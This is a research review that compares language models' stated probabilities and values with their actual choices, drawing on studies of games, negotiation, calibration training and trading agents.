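Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from their choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied this distinction to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked about 23 general principles in ten wordings each, then presented concrete scenarios in which each option fitted one of two competing principles. They used a fresh conversation for every prompt because they had noticed that models tended to stay consistent with their earlier answers.

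The paper compares how often each model endorsed a principle in general with how often it followed the same principle in the scenarios. The two rates differed by 0.37 on average for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini. A model that endorsed a principle in 90% of the wordings and followed it in 53% of the scenarios would have a gap of 0.37. These rates, which the paper calls prior and context-dependent probabilities, measure how often a model chooses a principle. They don't measure how likely it thinks any event is, so they can't show whether it acts on its beliefs about the world.

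Some of the gaps aren't real inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and chose to have a car swerve into one person to spare five. When swerving would hit two people instead of one, the model chose not to swerve. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, although agreeing to sacrifice one person doesn't commit the model to sacrificing two.

In a more troubling example, the model played a man named Peter and chose a very attractive partner over one with a higher income. When it played a woman named Kate, with the same looks and income as Peter, it chose the partner with the higher income. It attributed Kate's choice to compatibility and didn't mention gender, the only thing that had changed.

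The size of such gaps depends on which answers a model is allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs to produce a stated ranking, then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick one value in each comparison, Llama 3.1 405B's two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When they could also answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" in the comparisons, its correlation rose to about 0.7, because only clear preferences counted toward the stated ranking. But when the models could give those answers in the dilemmas too, many did so nearly every time, and the correlations fell to around zero or below.

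Gu and colleagues had to exclude Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a similar reason, since it stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions. A deployed agent often can't answer "Depends", so it will make choices that its stated principles don't cover.

Mahajan and colleagues also added each model's own stated ranking to the dilemma prompts. This often made the choices less consistent with the ranking, including for all the Claude models. By contrast, adding a model's own probability to a diagnosis prompt made its decisions much more consistent. One number about the case at hand is probably easier to apply than a ranked list of 16 values without weights.

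Stated preferences can look reliable if researchers test them only against more answers of the same kind. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes predicted further choices of that kind with 94% accuracy, but the preferences failed to motivate the models in behavioral experiments. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict how the models would play the last round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models took for themselves. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models perform the tasks they chose, to avoid relying on hypothetical answers.

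### Naming the reason for a choice

A model might also be wrong about why it made a particular choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four small models choose between pairs of options, with and without reasoning. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. Right after choosing, the model named the attribute that had mattered most.

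To check these answers, Freedman and Toni fitted a formula to each model's earlier choices:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{A})}{\Pr(\text{B})} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f.$$

Here $d_f$ is the difference between the two options on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the weight that attribute appears to have in the model's choices. The attribute with the largest $\beta_f d_f$ in favor of the predicted option counts as the driver of the choice. The probability in the formula is the chance that the model picks A. The weights are priorities, and the model never estimates how likely either drug is to work.

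The formula predicted 80% of new choices, while the attribute the model named matched the driver in 61% of cases. Freedman and Toni also asked the models, in a fresh conversation, to score each attribute from 0 to 1 for how decisive it was. Those scores identified the driver equally often, so the models were no more accurate when they gave the reason in the same reply as the choice.

The 61% figure makes the models look worse than they are. In about a fifth of cases, the formula predicted the wrong choice, so the attribute it identified as the driver favored the option the model had rejected and was unlikely to match the reason the model gave. When Freedman and Toni instead defined the driver by the model's actual choice, the attribute the model named differed from the driver in 42% of the cases where the top two attributes were closest, and in only 11% of the cases where the driver was clearest.

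In 314 cases where the named attribute and the driver differed, removing the driver from the prompt changed the choice 59% of the time, while removing the named attribute changed it 36% of the time. The models' explanations therefore contained some information about what mattered, but their earlier choices better predicted what would change the decision.

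## Beliefs tracked while a model reasons and acts

An agent's beliefs change as it reads, reasons and sees the results of its actions, so a probability elicited at the start may be out of date by the time the agent acts. Several groups have therefore measured a model's beliefs at each decision and compared them with its next move. Most used games, because the game program records the hidden facts and researchers can often calculate the best move.

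Okcu and colleagues analyzed 3,194 decisions by the open model gpt-oss-20b in a grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step, the model received the whole grid but none of its earlier moves. It reasoned in text, then chose one of four directions.

Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs in two ways. They trained probes to read from the model's internal activity where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The probes used the activity just before the model started reasoning and just after it finished. They also asked the model direct questions about the grid, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall.

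Okcu and colleagues inferred what the agent values with inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for values that explain the observed choices. They assumed the agent chooses moves by a softmax rule based on the value of the situation each move leads to.

### Splitting regret into two parts

Suppose a probe gives a 60% chance that the agent is at position A and a 40% chance that it is at B, and the inferred values are these:

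| Move | Value at A | Value at B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 4 |

If the agent moves right, its expected value is 4. An agent that learned its position before moving would always get 10, so the expected regret is 6. Of that regret, 2 comes from moving right when moving up was better given the agent's beliefs, and 4 comes from not knowing its position.

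In general, let $q$ be the belief over possible states, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$. The expected regret is $\Delta = R + I$, where

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\,Q(s,a') - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\,Q(s,a),$$

$$I = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\bigl[\max_{a'} Q(s,a')\bigr] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\,Q(s,a').$$

$R$ is the belief–action gap, and $I$ is the value of perfect information about the state. Okcu and colleagues obtained the "before reasoning" figures by making the model choose a direction without reasoning.

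| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy (spread) of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning reduced the gap by more than 40%, even though the decoded beliefs became less precise. On states not seen in training, the probes identified the agent's exact cell 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterward, compared with 2.6% for guessing. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make a model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

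However, the gap can shrink just because the belief becomes less certain, even if the agent makes the same move. In the example, moving right would have a gap of 8 if the probe assigned A a 90% probability, but a gap of zero at 50%. By the end of its reasoning, the model may have worked out its move and no longer need to represent its position where the probe reads it. The measured gap could then fall without any change in how the model uses its beliefs. On the unseen states, total regret fell only from 0.700 to 0.670, because a rise in the value of perfect information offset three quarters of the fall in the gap.

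The inferred values are also unreliable. On states left out of the fitting, they predicted 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. If the values are wrong, a move that suits the agent's real preferences can look like a mistake. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so a difference in how well they fitted could affect the comparison.

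In a related experiment with four rooms, training the value model on the best moves instead of the agent's own raised accuracy from 45% to 96%. This suggests that the model's internal activity contains better information about what to do than its behavior reflects. But the best moves would be easier to predict in any case, because they follow a fixed rule while the agent's moves include some random variation.

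The model's answers to direct questions were often more accurate than the probes. Okcu and colleagues compared the two on 15 states and found that the model's answers about neighboring walls were always right, while the probes were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. But the model answered in separate runs, where it may have worked out facts that it hadn't used when choosing a move, so they left these answers out when calculating the gap. The same caution applies to the three illustrative failures in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose it.

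### When a model settles on an action

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and made it choose a direction. They defined commitment as the point after which its preferred direction no longer changed. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, with about 520 tokens left. Before that point, the preferred direction changed six times on average.

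The model rarely corrected a belief when it changed its preferred move. Across 682 such changes, its answers to six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door changed in correctness only 14 times. In 66 of the 161 cases where it switched from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. However, the questions covered only facts visible in the grid, and an agent can know where every wall is and still plan a bad route. The answers helped somewhat to predict when the model was about to switch to a worse move.

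The text of the reasoning strongly affected the model's choice. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time if the probability of its eventual move was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. By contrast, adding a pattern associated with a particular move to the model's internal activity worked no better than adding a random one. Replacing all the activity over the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced the intended move in 21% of cases.

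In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model committed to a choice much later. The model played 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by defecting. After every sentence of its reasoning, Das and Dube measured the model's belief about its opponent's strategy and whether the model would defect.

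The belief settled a median of 29% of the way through the reasoning when the opponent always defected, and 88% when the opponent copied the model's previous move. The choice settled later, at about 98%. Changes in the belief also predicted later changes in the choice better than the reverse, so the belief seemed to lead the choice here.

The two studies' results may differ partly because they define settling differently. Das and Dube looked for the point where the probabilities stopped departing from their final values, while Okcu and colleagues required only that the same move remain the most probable. When Okcu and colleagues instead required the eventual move's probability to stay above 80%, the median settling point rose from 49% to 65%. The tasks also differ, and a player who must identify an opponent from a history of moves has good reason to wait before choosing.

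Other results on when models settle on a decision are also mixed. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often reach a stable answer in a single step, well before their reasoning ends. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes use a model's internal activity to predict, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Altering that activity changed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark.

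A probe can find information that a model is not yet using, so a successful early prediction may make a belief or choice look more settled than it is. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), probes could read relevant information early on arithmetic problems, but the answer the model would give if interrupted usually became reliably correct only near the end.

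### Confident captures in chess

In the grid world, the model could see all the information it needed. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested beliefs about a hidden fact, using a chess variant in which players can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. Capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. Each turn, the model's reply included both its move and its probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was.

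Joshi looked at captures where the model had given the captured piece at least a 50% chance of being royal. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right in 1 of 62 such captures (0 of 22 in one batch of games and 1 of 40 in another). The other configurations did better, but on few captures. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8, and Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24, and in 4 of 10 when it could write longer replies.

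The low hit rate is less of a failure than the high confidence. The opponent was a simple program that transferred royal status at nearly random times. Once the royal piece could no longer be deduced from the rules, no method Joshi tried reliably beat giving every piece the same probability, even with access to the game's internal state. A well-calibrated model would therefore rarely have given any piece a probability of 50% or more. Captures are also a biased sample, because a piece that is open to capture is less likely to be the royal one. But when Joshi scored the stated probabilities on all turns, they still did worse than equal probabilities.

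False beliefs may not have caused these captures. A player who gives a piece a 70% chance of being royal has a good reason to take it, but chess players capture pieces for many other reasons. In 91 captures where Joshi checked the model's list of candidates, the captured piece was on the list only 24 times, about as often as expected by chance. In one game, the model put 70% and 20% on two squares, captured a piece on a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece happened to be royal.

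As in the contract game, a false belief can still predict an action. In chess, for example, a model that wrongly thinks a piece is royal may capture it. An agent on a grid can also correctly report a wall and then walk into it, so a true report may not predict the next move. Checking reports only against the facts would miss the grid error, and checking them only against actions would miss the chess error, so a developer who lets an agent act alone whenever it is confident needs to do both.

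### Card games and hidden roles

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found many cases where a model had accurate information but didn't act on it. They tested three open models in card games, hidden-identity games and repeated games with two possible actions. For four of the five hidden facts tested, probes of the models' internal activity were more accurate than the models' own reports. In the two-action games, choosing the best response to the belief decoded by the probe would have raised the model's payoff about 95% of the time.

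But the probes were trained on the true answers, so they find the most accurate information available, which may not be what the model believes. For the opponent's strategy, a similar predictor using only the visible history did nearly as well as the probe. The models also had to choose without writing any reasoning. However, they also failed to make the best use of the beliefs they stated, and this makes the result more convincing because it doesn't depend on a probe.

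In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) asked three older open models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, to state a belief at every decision in five games, including two forms of poker. The models chose a best response to their stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with about 37% for random choices. In games where a model's actions varied with the situation, two models beat chance by 19 and 17 percentage points, and the third was 4 points below chance.

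Kingston and colleagues asked for the model's belief in a separate call, after the model had acted and without showing it the action. A mismatch between the two could mean that the model ignored its belief or that it acted on a different one. It is harder to tell which because only the belief prompt described an opponent who couldn't be exploited.

*MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) found that reports predicted actions much better in Mafia, a party game in which players try to vote out a hidden mafia. After every public message, Karpov and colleagues questioned each player on a copy of its conversation, so the questions couldn't influence the game. In 30 games played by a DeepSeek model, 176 of 204 votes (86%) went to the player whom the voter had just ranked most suspicious. Random votes would have matched 23.5% of the time.

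The beliefs behind those votes were often wrong. When players were 80% to 100% confident about someone's role, their average confidence was 90%, but they were right only 61% of the time. An observer could therefore predict the votes well from the reports without learning who was in the mafia.

The wording of the question probably explains much of the success. "Who is most suspicious?" is almost the same question as "Whom do you vote for?", while finding the best response in poker requires a calculation. In one game, a player called Bailey reported 75% confidence that another player, Gray, was a villager, but ranked Gray as the most suspicious and voted for Gray. Bailey's vote matched the ranking, though a prediction based on the probability would have been a vote for someone else.

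### Negotiation and web tasks

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models negotiate prices with a simulated buyer or seller. With each offer, the model also estimated the other side's price limit, urgency and bargaining stance. Over ten rounds, the errors in these estimates stayed flat or grew for every leading model. Grok 4.20, which made the most accurate estimates, earned only middling profits.

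Zhang and colleagues then gave the models the correct probabilities, calculated from the negotiation so far. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed 1% of the gap in profit between the model and a calculated reference strategy. When told the other side's true characteristics, however, the model did better than the reference. It could evidently use the facts once it knew them, so its difficulty was deciding under uncertainty. GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, gained little from either kind of help.

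In a simulated car sale, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents held accurate beliefs that affected their offers, but not to their benefit. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without getting enough in return. The buyer's average score rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the seller's fell by 0.044. Someone who assumed that the seller would exploit its knowledge would have predicted the wrong offers, and would have done better by looking at the concessions it made in earlier negotiations.

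There is less evidence from web tasks. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) describes experiments in which the text in a page's underlying code contradicted what the page showed on screen, so an agent's click revealed which source it had relied on. This identifies the belief behind an action directly but doesn't show how sure the agent was.

### Whether an early probability still holds at the moment of action

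When evidence arrives during a task, a probability elicited early on quickly becomes useless for predicting actions. In the first round of the Mafia games, 92% of the players' guesses about roles were "unknown", and they identified 1.5% of the mafia members they assessed. By the second round they identified 62.5%, so their first-round guesses would have been almost no help in predicting their later votes.

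If an evaluator updates the early probability using Bayes' theorem, the result may differ from the model's own updated belief. Sobotka and colleagues found that changes in the models' internal beliefs followed the theorem less closely as a game went on. By the tenth round of the two-action games, the correlation between the actual changes and those implied by the theorem had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the actual changes tended to be too small.

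A model's beliefs and preferred actions can change while it reasons, even without new evidence. In 95% of the prisoner's dilemma rounds where the model finally misidentified the opponent that copied its moves, it had held the correct belief earlier in its reasoning. In the grid world, the model's answers about its surroundings were equally accurate before and after it committed to a move, so an early answer would have remained valid, but its preferred move kept changing.

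Tests on isolated positions can also overestimate how often a model will give a usable probability. In the chess study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned a valid move and set of probabilities 89% of the time when given a single position, but 61% during real games.

A probability elicited at the start therefore can't generally stand in for the belief an agent holds when it acts. It is a reasonable substitute when the agent decides soon afterward and learns nothing new in between, as in most one-shot experiments. Smolin and Wilder's branching test showed the value of asking just before the action, which matters even more on longer tasks. Even then, one answer may not be enough. When Karpov and colleagues asked the same question five times at each of nine saved points, 47% of the pairs of answers disagreed, mostly during introductions and the secret night phase.

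## Training models to act on the probabilities they state

When a model's decisions don't follow from its stated probabilities, a developer can try to train it until they do. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (October 2026), Yamin and colleagues tried this with six open Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models, labeled 2B to 12B. They chose small models because some organizations must keep data on their own machines, and others can't accept the cost or delay of a leading model. Other groups have trained models to state their confidence more accurately or to make better decisions, but haven't trained the decisions to follow from the stated confidence.

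### One decision in eight forms

Yamin and colleagues built 200 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loans, machine failures and phishing websites. In the earlier example, which is one of these cases, the model decides whether to offer academic support to a student who has passed none of nine courses. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, so the model should offer support if the probability of dropout is above 0.091.

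The benchmark presents every such decision in eight forms with the same threshold. With the student's costs, six of them look like this:

| Forms | If the model acts | If the model holds |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention, insurance | Pay 100 to avoid a loss of 1,100 if the student drops out | Lose 1,100 if the student drops out |
| Bet, trading contract | Lose 100, or gain 1,000 if the student drops out | Neither gain nor lose |
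| Contingency fee, holding out for a better price | Receive 1,100 only if the student drops out | Receive 100 for certain |

The other two forms give ratios instead of amounts. One describes a mistake as ten times as bad as the opposite mistake, and the second offers ten times as much reward for one correct choice as for the opposite correct choice.

Yamin and colleagues also varied the costs, which gave thresholds of 0.091, 0.167, 0.5, 0.833 and 0.909. A model that assigns an 80% probability to the student dropping out should act at the three lower thresholds and not act at the two higher ones.

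### Two ways to fail

Each model first estimated the probability from the evidence alone in five separate conversations, and the average of these estimates was its reference belief $p_E$. In a new conversation, the model saw the same evidence with the payoffs and gave a probability $p'$ and a decision in one reply.

The average size of $p' - p_E$ measures how far the payoffs move the belief. Some movement is only random variation between answers. If a single answer has a standard deviation of $\sigma_A$ without payoffs and $\sigma_C$ with them, the average difference from noise alone is

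$$\text{floor} = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_A^2/5}, \qquad \text{excess} = \sqrt{\max(\text{measured}^2 - \text{floor}^2,\ 0)}.$$

With both standard deviations at 0.1, the floor is about 0.09. If the measured difference is 0.20, the excess is about 0.18.

The other measure is the share of decisions that contradict the probability stated in the same reply. It ignores whether that probability has changed from an earlier answer. If a model first gives the student a 60% chance of dropping out, then writes 5% after seeing the payoffs and withholds support, this measure counts no error. A quiz-style probability predicts the decision only if both measures are low.

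Before training, when the models answered without reasoning, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probabilities they stated, and the payoffs shifted their beliefs by 0.16 to 0.24 more than noise alone would. A model that ignored the payoffs and acted whenever the event was more likely than not would contradict its stated probabilities about 30% of the time, if those probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The untrained models may therefore have made little use of the payoffs when deciding.

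Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models. The three smaller models contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of decisions, even with reasoning or a worked example. Beliefs still moved by 0.10 to 0.27 under these prompts, so reasoning improved the decisions more than it stabilized the beliefs.

### What the models learned

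The training method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Each example pairs the model's own reference belief with the action it implies. If a model's five estimates of the student's dropout risk average 0.62, the example answer is 0.62 with "intervene" at a threshold of 0.091 and with "hold" at a threshold of 0.833. The examples do not include whether the student actually dropped out, so the training cannot make the forecasts more accurate, and a model with wrong beliefs learns to act on them consistently.

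Yamin and colleagues trained one version of each model to give only the probability and the decision, and another to write out its reasoning and carry the probability through the payoff calculation. The training cases came from 15 of the 20 datasets, and each run left out two of the eight forms. In some runs the two omitted forms had the same structure, such as the bet and the trading contract, so the model never saw that structure during training.

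Direct training reduced contradictions for every model in every test, and the improvement carried over well to new subjects, such as heart disease and gamma-ray signals. For five of the six models, the error rate on unseen datasets was within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar ones, and for the sixth it was lower. The models did much worse on new payoff structures, where 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability. They made fewer errors when the training had included another form with the same structure.

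Beliefs showed the opposite pattern. After direct training, payoffs moved them by only 0.02 to 0.12 beyond noise. An unfamiliar form added at most 0.02 to this movement, but an unfamiliar subject doubled or tripled it. The models may have learned to compare payoffs and to judge probabilities as separate skills. The payoff calculation is the same for loans as for heart disease, but a new form changes which amounts the model has to compare. The probability depends on the subject, and the training examples included the models' own probabilities only for the familiar subjects.

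Training with written reasoning gave the most consistent decisions overall, with under 2% contradictions on familiar forms for Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models. But on new payoff structures, three of the six models did worse than they had with a reasoning prompt and no training. These three seem to have replaced a more general calculation they already had with one that fitted the familiar forms.

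### When a cost is missing

The threshold can't be calculated without both costs, so no probability can settle the decision. To test whether models respond correctly when a cost is missing, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs in half of the items with irrelevant sentences of similar length. In the student's case, they replaced the cost of unnecessary support with a statement that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The correct response is to give a probability, say which cost is missing and make no decision.

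| Model version | Correctly says what, if anything, is missing | Contradictory decisions on complete items | Fully correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct | 11–43% | – | at most 30% |
| Trained for this task, direct | 85–99.7% | 12–27% | 78–94% |
| Trained for this task, with reasoning | 59–93% | 9–50% | lower than direct for every model |
| Routed system | 85–99.7% | 2–18% | 88–99% for five of six models |

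The untrained models did worse than a model that always declared the information complete, which would have been right on half of the items. After direct training, the models almost always spotted a missing cost, but they made more mistakes on complete items than the models trained only on complete items with reasoning.

The routed system uses two models. The first, trained to spot missing costs, passes an item on only if it classifies the item as complete. The second, trained on complete items with reasoning, then outputs its own probability and decision. For the smallest Gemma, routing did no better than direct training alone, though the two results were within two percentage points of each other.

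### Training the stated confidence

Most related work trains the number and leaves the decision alone. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, start from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. They have the model state a confidence $q$ as well and subtract its squared error:

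$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. The model does best by finding the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its accuracy was almost the same. On six other datasets, the ECE was 0.21 instead of 0.46. Calibration improved greatly, but the reward does not connect the model's stated confidence to a later choice, such as whether to proceed alone or call a human.

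Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, applied the same idea to agents with tools. Search made a small Qwen model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. They suggest this is because code gives error messages when something fails, but a search nearly always returns something, and the agent treats getting any results as support for its answer.

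Under the reward used by Damani and colleagues, the agent's calibration improved greatly, but its accuracy on one set of search questions fell from 43% to 22%. This reward doesn't penalize a wrong answer given with zero confidence, and it only weakly rewards improvement on difficult questions because the expected reward is $p^2$, where $p$ is the chance of success. Raising that chance from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03, compared with 0.10 under the usual reward. Xuan and colleagues therefore changed the reward so that any correct answer gets a higher reward than any wrong one. Accuracy recovered to 46%, and the ECE was 0.30, down from 0.53 without calibration training. Agents trained on a fixed copy of Wikipedia also remained better calibrated when they used a live search service. But the evaluation covers only the final answer and its confidence, not whether an agent searches again when its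 confidence is low.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate, simple statistical model to estimate the probability that the agent succeeded. This calibrator uses 48 features of the agent's token probabilities, such as how they vary within a step and change between steps. Trained on seven other datasets, it had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, compared with 0.382 for the token probabilities of the last step.

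The calibrator corrected the level of confidence much more than it improved the ranking of successes above failures. Its AUROC on GAIA was 0.647, up from 0.607. It also transferred poorly between some tasks. On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a calibrator trained on multiple-choice questions had an ECE of about 0.5, compared with 0.03 for one trained on similar questions. The agent never sees the score, so its choices stay the same. A developer could use the score to decide which finished jobs to check, but then the developer would be acting on the probability, not the agent.

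### Training the decision without a number

Researchers have also trained models to decide when to answer, without asking them for a probability. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*) put a confidence target in the prompt, such as 0.9, and told the model to answer only if its confidence was higher. A correct answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost $t/(1-t)$ points at target $t$. The model declined about equally often whatever the target. They had more success when the model stated a confidence and a separate rule compared it with the target.

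*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the training algorithm scales rewards. The algorithm samples several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight answers are right. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. After the division, wrong answers score −1.73 and right ones 0.58 at both targets, so the model cannot learn that mistakes are worse at the higher target.

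They removed the division and reduced the size of the rewards at high targets so that the largest penalties didn't dominate the training. With these changes, as the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions that a model with 4 billion parameters declined rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. Its decisions followed the instruction, but its accuracy was still below the 0.9 target.

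Some models partly follow an instructed confidence threshold without being trained to do so. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 27B gave its own confidence too little weight relative to the threshold. A one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about two-thirds of a point in the threshold.

He and colleagues also compared their models with ones trained using the reward from Damani and colleagues, with software applying the cutoff to the stated confidence. On a score that counts both mistakes and missed opportunities, training the model to decide whether to answer worked better than the external cutoff for a model with 30 billion parameters and worse for one with 4 billion. So there is little evidence that a developer who needs only an answer-or-decline rule should train the model to apply it. With the external cutoff, the decision always follows the stated confidence. The model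 that decides for itself states no confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probability elicited separately would predict when it declines.

### From structured items to open-ended work

None of these experiments trained a model on structured decisions and then tested it on open-ended ones. The closest evidence on transfer is the error rate of 16% to 43% on new payoff structures, which isn't encouraging, because an insurance decision is much more like a bet than either is like a request to clean up a server. But the models were small. Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models handled new framings well with no special training, so a capable model might also generalize better from examples like these.

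The missing-cost training could even make a model less useful in deployment. Users rarely say how bad each mistake would be, so a model that followed this training would decline to decide in most ordinary conversations. A useful assistant has to infer that missing an emergency is usually worse than an unnecessary hospital visit. The training examples also always asked for a probability together with the decision. When nobody asks for one, the model has no written number to follow, so its decisions may match its probabilities less closely.

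Developers could instead supply the probabilities in the prompt. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested this on short tasks with several steps. In one, an agent has to load a data file without knowing its format. It can test the format first or run its code on a guess, and each action carries a penalty that reduces the final reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that always tested first, even when the penalty for guessing was small. When the prompt included probabilities for the possible formats, which a small trained predictor estimated from file names, the agent adapted its behavior to the penalties. The average reward after training rose only from 0.259 to 0.268, partly because always testing first was already a good strategy under some penalties.

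Without further training, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters made even better use of supplied probabilities in a puzzle about finding a prize in one of three boxes. When allowed to reason, it followed the best strategy in 94% of games with the probabilities and 23% without them. So a small model can plan several steps ahead using probabilities in its prompt. But these tasks name the uncertain facts and list the possible actions and their penalties, which an open-ended request doesn't. The result also doesn't show that the model would act on a probability it had reported in another conversation.

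Practice at making decisions may help models act on their reasoning, even if the training involves no explicit probabilities. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied Gemma 2 models on bandit problems, where a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The models' reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they chose the option that had given the best rewards so far. Reinforcement learning on the game's rewards narrowed this gap between reasoning and action.

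*PaperGuide* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters as an agent that reads research papers, then ran a small test of transfer on a bandit problem with three options. When the model's reasoning identified the best option, it chose that option 50% of the time, compared with 42% for the model without this training and 33% for random choice. This tested transfer from agent work to a structured problem, but a developer who trains a model on items like the student's would need transfer in the other direction.

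## Evidence from systems in real use and from realistic tests

Researchers could test quiz-style probabilities most directly by taking decisions that a model made for real users from a working system's logs, asking the same model for the relevant probabilities in fresh conversations, and checking whether its answers predict the decisions. The comparison of ChatGPT Health's triage decisions with GPT-5-mini's probabilities came close to this, but ChatGPT Health was responding to test messages, not to patients.

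Trading agents leave a better record because every order is logged and some agents must state a number when they place one. None of the trading studies below includes a separate test question, so none makes the full comparison, but they show how a number given at the time of a decision relates to that decision.

### Numbers recorded with trading decisions

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a contest that ran until November 3, 2025. Six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Max, each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money. Every two to three minutes, each model received price data and the state of its account, then chose to buy, sell, hold or close a position. It gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with each action.

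Qwen3-Max routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest. Qwen3-Max also took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's. This is weak evidence that confidence drives the size of a trade, because there were only six models and Nof1's prompt tied position size to the stated confidence. The confidence scores appeared unrelated to trading performance.

Nof1 published one of Claude's trades in full. At the end of that trade, Claude had three open positions, with confidence scores of 0.62, 0.68 and 0.72. Leverage (the size of a position relative to the money behind it) rose with confidence, from 8 to 15 to 20, but the amounts Claude recorded as at risk did not, at $595, $358 and $997. Whether Claude's bets followed its confidence therefore depends on how one measures a bet. The published output also lists leverage and quantity before confidence, so the confidence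 score may describe a choice Claude had already made.

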